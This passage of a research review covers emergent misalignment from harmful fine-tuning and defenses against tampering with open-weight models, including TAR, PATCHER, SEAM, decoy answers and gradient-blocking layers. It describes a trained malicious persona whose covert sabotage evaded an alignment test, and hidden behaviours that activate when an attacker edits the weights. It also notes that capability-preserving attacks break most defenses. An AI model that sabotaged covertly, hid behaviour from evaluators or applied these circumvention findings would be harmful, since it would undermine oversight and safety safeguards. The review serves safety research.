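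The researchers fine-tuned these models and an untrained baseline on bad financial, medical or sports advice and asked them eight general questions. They also tried insecure code, but left those runs out of the main results because every model, including the baseline, kept an alignment score above 94 out of 100, so there was almost no misalignment to prevent. The table shows results for some of the characters, averaged over the three kinds of advice. "Seriously misaligned" means a score of 30 or less.

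| Character trained first | Seriously misaligned, Qwen2.5 7B | Mean score, Qwen2.5 7B | Mean score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Sycophantic | 4.8% | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| Sarcastic | 5.3% | 85.4 | 65.9 |
| Malicious | 6.0% | 85.1 | not tested |

On Qwen, the characters' mean scores were all above the baseline and within about a point of each other. Even the malicious character, whose traits include a quiet pleasure in causing harm, did slightly better than having no character. This seems to be evidence against the idea that practice at being a villain makes harmful training more effective.

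This is weak evidence, though, because the drop from 7.0% to 6.0% amounts to 12 answers out of 1,200, which could easily be chance. The malicious character also works by covert sabotage and avoids open hostility. It scored 98.1 on a small version of the same test before the harmful fine-tuning, so the test evidently couldn't detect the character's trained malice.

*Context Awareness* attributes the protection to a skill at telling different kinds of message apart, such as a flawed training example and a description of who the model should be. If that skill were the main cause, traits written to teach it should work especially well. Used alone, those traits gave a serious misalignment rate of 7.9%, no better than the baseline. Combining them with traits for good character gave the lowest rate, 3.8%, but on only about 240 answers.

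A simpler explanation is that any extra round of fine-tuning makes a model harder to change. Testing this would require a model trained for just as long on neutral data without a character. There is some evidence that training the model to be good did more than delay the shift toward misalignment. During the harmful fine-tuning, the baseline's activations moved quickly in the misaligned direction and then leveled off. The activations of the model trained to be good moved more slowly and leveled off at a much lower point.

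Giving the model good examples even earlier, during pretraining, doesn't seem to help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI. The model whose mixture had extra examples of well-behaved AI was less misaligned at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

The Llama model trained to be sarcastic is the clearest case of preparatory training doing harm. After the harmful fine-tuning, 17.2% of its answers were seriously misaligned, while the Llama models trained to be good or loving each gave none in 1,200 attempts. Its worst answers were formulaic and sneering, often beginning with "Oh yes" or "Ah yes". OpenAI had found that training on blatantly bad advice strengthens several internal features related to sarcasm. A model already trained to be sarcastic may therefore fit such advice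 more easily by becoming more contemptuous.

Qwen fits this account less well, since the same character protected it slightly and its worst answers were often not sarcastic. The judge may also have marked Llama down for sneering that predated the harmful data, so a full comparison needs Llama's score from before the fine-tuning. Nobody tested the malicious character on Llama, where the test would have been most informative.

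### Diversion or an easier path

These characters were always active, whereas an auxiliary task would train a malicious character to appear only with a cue. Later harmful training without the cue could then make this character the default. The first section modeled this backfire hypothesis by adding a third weight, b, which makes the prediction w + v(c + b).

A prepared mode can activate without its cue for two reasons. The harmful prompts may resemble the cue, which raises c on those prompts and leaves unrelated prompts unaffected. Alternatively, training may raise b, which activates the mode on all prompts, and only this harms the default. The owl experiment seems to be the second case, because the fine-tuned model answered a question about favorite animals as if the adapter were attached, even though the question has nothing to do with finance.

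*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also supports this kind of shift. It identified a small set of activation directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training on harmful data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so this experiment doesn't separate learning the harmful behavior from generalizing it.

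Fine-tuning may do more than shift a model toward an existing villain character. In a small 2026 comparison of published misaligned models with their originals, fine-tuning moved the internal representations of nearly all characters in a similar direction, even in a control model that stayed aligned. Within each model family, misalignment was higher where the assistant character had moved further than the rest. The first pattern suggests that fine-tuning changes every character, and a separate malicious mode could neither absorb that change nor speed it up much.

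In the toy model, diversion and backfire can happen together. Suppose the auxiliary task has set v to 1, and the model then trains to completion on harmful data without the cue. The default behavior becomes harmful sooner than in an unprepared model and ends up just as harmful. But w reaches only about 0.47, and the other 0.53 comes from v multiplied by b. If v is a detachable module, the developer can delete it and remove just over half of the harm. If the cue is a phrase, the developer has nothing to delete, so the only effect is that the default behavior becomes harmful sooner.

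Preparation can also fail by making the cue less distinct. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned a model first with no system prompt, then on another task under a particular prompt. The first round could make the second one's effects spread further beyond its prompt, and it brought the model's internal state under that prompt closer to its default state. When the researchers deliberately trained a model on unrelated web text to answer alike with and without the prompt, the effects of later training also spread more widely.

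The repair that Gautam and colleagues use to seal an inoculated model does much the same thing, so a sealed model may leak more if the developer trains it under the same prompt again. It also suggests that a good auxiliary task should push the cued state away from the default. Training the model to behave maliciously with the cue and well without it may achieve this, but it also gives the model practice at behaving maliciously.

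An experiment could compare these effects using three copies of a model. One would learn to be malicious on cue, one would learn something harmless on the same cue, such as talking like a pirate, and one would get no preparation. Each would then train on the same harmful data, once with the cue and once without it, and the experiment would test its default behavior at several points during training. If the malicious mode keeps harmful training from affecting the default, the first copy should have the best default behavior when trained with the cue. If it makes harmful behavior easier to learn, the first copy should have the worst default behavior when trained without the cue, especially early on. The pirate copy controls for the effects of having a cue and extra training.

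## Open-weight models: when the attacker controls the training

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave out the inoculation prompt, detach the adapter or ignore the gradient mask. Any protection against this attacker has to be in the weights before the developer releases them.

### What a defense has to achieve

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets four conditions for such a defense:

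- **Resistance.** The developer chooses a measure of harm and the highest acceptable score. A strongly resistant model stays below that score however long the attacker trains it. A weakly resistant one stays below it for longer than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability.** The defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original, and it is no easier to jailbreak.
- **Generalization.** The defense works against harmful data that the developer didn't have. This data may come from the same domain as the developer's examples or, in a harder test, from a different one.
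- **Trainability.** Other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, but without it many people would have innocent reasons to undo the defense.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore realistically aim only for weak resistance, which increases the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs.

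A malicious mode behind a cue fails the first condition, as case (a) of the two-weight model showed.

Keeping knowledge out of the weights works better. A model trained with SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as one trained on strictly filtered data. But Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering durably keeps out knowledge of whole scientific domains, but not simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning often targets such tendencies, which a model can learn from very little data.

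### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, prepares a model by attacking it over and over during safety training. It has two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, it measures the loss at points along this simulated attack and works out how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would do better. It updates the original, discards the copy and starts a new attack.

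The hope is to find starting weights from which harmful training makes little progress. The two-weight model has no such weights. In case (a), n steps of harmful training take the default weight from w₀ to

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.1 and n = 10, a default that starts at 0 ends at about 0.65. The outer loop can bring this end point back to 0 only by starting the default at about −1.87. A model that far on the other side of good behavior might refuse harmless requests, so the added resistance could reduce stability. The attacker can also train for ten more steps and still reach 0.65. A real network has many more weights, and some settings of them may slow harmful training rather than only move its starting point further away.

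In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues criticized the evidence for durable safeguards. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, concludes from it that a durability test is misleading unless the tester develops a new attack against the defended model and states what the attacker can do. Casper and colleagues cite the same paper to argue that results also depend heavily on the attack's settings, and that a defense that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against another.

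TAR's simulated attacks are also short. Each outer step needs a new one, so longer attacks quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates one attack of 300 steps and records the attack vector δ, the total change in the weights. It then reuses this vector for 1,000 steps of safety training with the loss

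α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to be safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before the attack. The researchers set α to ½ and repeated the whole cycle 15 times. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.5 for TAR and one for ordinary safety training.

On the two-weight model with the ten-step attack above, this procedure settles at w = −0.48 before the attack and +0.48 after it, splitting the damage between the released model and the attacked one. In the real experiments, simulated attacks also came to raise the loss on safe answers more slowly than they did after ordinary safety training. So PATCHER seems to have made the model less sensitive to the attack as well as moving its starting point.

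The researchers also derive how far PATCHER's training gradient can be from the ideal one. If the real attack lasts T steps and the simulated one S steps, with S no larger than T, the relative error is at most about

η [M₋T + M₊G(T − S)]

M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G bounds the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when S equals T, because the method leaves out how the path of the attack depends on the starting weights. The derivation also assumes that the developer and the attacker use the same harmful data.

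The results suggest that this last assumption matters a lot. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 1.5B each defense, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmful examples and math problems. PATCHER's training had used other examples from BeaverTails, the first dataset in the table. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from AdvBench, a separate test set, that got a maximally harmful answer.

| Defense | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attack with Toxic-DPO |
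|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Vaccine trains the model to tolerate shifts in its internal representations, and Booster simulates a single harmful step. PATCHER did far better than either on familiar data, but on Toxic-DPO its advantage over ordinary safety training nearly disappeared. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but going further helped much less.

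In this comparison, TAR did worse than no special defense. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method and used a small model, so it may understate how well TAR can work.

### Making harmful training destructive

A developer can also accept that the attacker will change the weights and try to make the change ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Its training loss has three parts:

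L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_H, g_B)

Here g_H is the gradient on harmful examples and g_B is the gradient on ordinary ones. Minimizing the last term makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. By the first-order rule, a training step on harmful examples then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. The defenses in earlier sections try to bring a similar dot product up to zero so that harmful training doesn't change the model's default behavior. SEAM makes the dot product as negative as possible, and its second gradient measures the model's general abilities rather than its good behavior.

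L_unlearn makes the harmful answers less likely, so the attack takes longer and the damage has more time to build up. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without L_refuse, even before any attack, the model's general abilities fell almost to chance.

Minimizing the cosine directly would require second derivatives, which would take too much computation for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead compute each gradient at the current weights and again at slightly shifted ones, then divide the difference by the size of the shift.

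SEAM does well on stability and trainability. It was applied to Llama 2 7B using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. Before any attack, the resulting model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and learned harmless tasks about as well.

To test generalization, they built the defense from seven categories of harm and attacked the model with examples from the other categories. "Harm" is the average score from a harm classifier, and "ability" is the average on the general tests, both in percent.

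| Attacker's learning rate, relative to the lowest | Harm, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The model collapsed under strong attacks, as intended. Under the weakest attack, shown in the first row, it narrowly met the definition of a compromised model used elsewhere in the paper, which is a harm score above 10 with ability above 30.

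When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset, SEAM's harm score was still only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and its general abilities hardly fell. The harmless examples probably repaired the damage to those abilities as it occurred. This helps someone who accidentally fine-tunes on flawed data, but it also suggests that the collapse isn't inevitable. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small change to the weights reduces both losses.

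Wang and colleagues found that SEAM survived a few attacks designed against it. They left attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities to future work. According to Russinovich, researchers broke both SEAM and TAR in papers from May 2026, using attacks that preserve the model's abilities.

Chen and colleagues proposed self-degraded defense (SDD) in 2025 with a similar aim. It is meant to make a model less likely to give high-quality answers as harmful fine-tuning proceeds, so the attacker gets a compliant model of little use. SDD did poorly in the independent tests described below.

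### A decoy behind the refusal

*Fool's Gold* addresses a different attack, abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning. Russinovich assumes the edit will succeed and trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once its weights have been edited.

This requires a behavior that stays hidden until the attack. To test whether a model can learn one, Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker string on certain prompts. One condition simulated the weight edit whenever it trained the marker, while the other trained the marker in the unedited model. Both included the same training to keep the released model's refusals and ordinary answers unchanged. The results are averages over three runs, each tested on 101 new prompts.

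| Model state while learning the marker | Marker in the released model | Marker after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Unedited | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The attack therefore acts as a cue that the attacker supplies unintentionally. Similarly, in the experiments with a frozen adapter, later harmful training brought out a preference for owls.

But the 99.98% applies only to the weight edit, which is much easier to simulate during training than fine-tuning is. The developer knows the edit's form in advance, so the simulation can be almost exact. Fine-tuning can change the weights in many different ways depending on the data and settings, and it could also remove the marker.

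For the full defense, Russinovich replaced the marker with answers containing a critical error, given in response to dangerous chemical and biological requests. Russinovich established this behavior with a short round of supervised training, then used further rounds to sample answers from the attacked model and train it to prefer the flawed ones over the usable ones.

Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. After a fresh attack, 51–90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27–84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack. A language model judged these answers. When Russinovich used a human expert's ratings to correct the judge's, the estimated gains fell by about half.

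An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers, so errors in individual answers are a weak defense if the correct details keep recurring. Combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts tested with Qwen3 14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5 27B, although about half of the 27B model's individual answers had a fatal flaw.

Russinovich also fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3 14B to test whether the deception would persist. The table shows how often its answers had a fatal flaw and what share of the critical details they got right.

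| Model after the weight edit | Fatal flaw | Critical details correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.4% | about 52% |
| Defended | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| Defended, then 3,000 steps on harmless data | 42.4% | 16.0% |
| Defended, then trained on another model's hazardous answers | 29.5% | 38.0% |

Training on harmless data made the answers vaguer but no more correct. Training on hazardous answers from another model restored much of the missing information, and the defended model then got about as many details right as an undefended model given the same training (37.9%). However, the attacker had to find the information elsewhere, and the resulting model was less accurate than the undefended model had been before this extra training.

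The defense doesn't affect someone who gets past the released model's refusals with a clever prompt, because that doesn't edit the weights. It also fails if the original model is public, because the attacker can use that one instead. And it creates a new danger for people who download an edited copy without knowing about the decoys, because wrong instructions can be unsafe too. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might be more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

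### Layers that block gradients

Gradient routing relies on the training program to mask certain updates. *Gradient Immunity* instead builds the mask into the model by adding a layer that lets information through when the model answers a prompt but blocks the gradient from harmful examples during backpropagation.

The developer first collects the network's internal states on harmful examples and looks for directions in which none of them has any component. A fixed matrix W projects onto those directions. For a new state h, the layer computes

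r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

which is small if h resembles the harmful examples. If r is at or below a threshold, the layer sets the gradient to zero.

Suppose a state has two components and every harmful example has the form (x, 0). W then keeps only the second component. A harmful state (3, 0) gives r = 0, so the layer blocks its gradient. An ordinary state (3, 4) gives r = 4/5, so its gradient passes.

The method implements this check by multiplying h by the number hWhᵀ, whose gradient is zero whenever hW is zero. For (3, 4) this number is 16, so the output is (48, 64). A second component, the inverse adapter, then divides by 16 to restore the original state. For (3, 0) the number is zero and the state would be lost, so the real method uses directions in which harmful states are close to, but not exactly, zero.

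The researchers tested the layer on Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with three harmful datasets. Without it, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4% to 55% in one Qwen test and from 1% to 74% in the corresponding Llama test. With the layer, fine-tuning didn't change the rate in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The design of the test nearly guarantees this result. The researchers set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in a reference set that covered the attacker's data. A blocked example produces no gradient, so training on it can't change the weights below the layer. On two of the datasets, the threshold let all the safe examples through. On the third, BeaverTails, it blocked 21% of the safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, so the models would learn less from harmless fine-tuning.

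Harmful examples not used to build the layer still tended to have lower values of r than safe ones, but small changes in format can move an example out of the protected region. If a few such examples get through, large updates from them can shift the network's internal states until the layer no longer detects harm. Adding more harmful examples to the design doesn't fully solve this, because fewer directions remain that all of them avoid, and their values of r start to overlap with those of safe examples.

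Most importantly, the defense works only if the attacker leaves the layer in place. The researchers describe their setting as a partially protected release, in which the developer hardens a small part of the model and leaves the rest open to training. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected part. They suggest merging the layer with neighboring computations to make it harder to remove, but discuss this mainly in theory. In an ordinary open-weight release, the attacker can change the architecture and so can remove the layer, just as they could remove a mask from the training program.

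### How defenses fare in independent tests

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that caused the most harm without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

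Limiting how much ability the model can lose makes the test more realistic. When the search ran without this limit, one attack on Qwen3 8B cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may not be very useful, even if it complies with harmful requests.

Even with this limit, at least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Among the defended models, the published TAR model had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that gap came from not following the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

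Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers:

- SDD, Booster and two others left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
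- Two defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The attacked models still had average harm scores of at least 0.70.

Some of these methods work against the weaker attacks their developers had in mind. In one test, the attacker could train for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. With settings tuned for this attack, Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score was still at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. A defense like this could help a company that limits how its customers can fine-tune, or someone who accidentally fine-tunes on a few bad examples, but it offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

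The tests didn't include SEAM, PATCHER or methods that remove knowledge. Most of the models were small, although models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with in early experiments.

A review by Casper and colleagues gives the most direct estimate of current limits. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or steps, but Casper and colleagues know of none that resisted more than several hundred steps when other researchers tested it. That figure was already in a 2025 preprint of the review, so it predates PATCHER. PATCHER's developers tested it with 2,000 steps, but 80% of the training data was harmless and nobody else ran the test.

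The number of fine-tuning steps a defense withstands is also a rough measure of its strength. In case (a), the model's default behavior after n small steps depends almost entirely on the learning rate η times n, so an attacker who doubles the learning rate needs about half as many steps. Two defenses that each withstand 500 steps may therefore differ greatly in strength if the tests used different learning rates or batch sizes.

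Even a defense that greatly increases the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable harmful data could be a bigger obstacle than running the training, but they say it is unclear how much that would slow an attacker.
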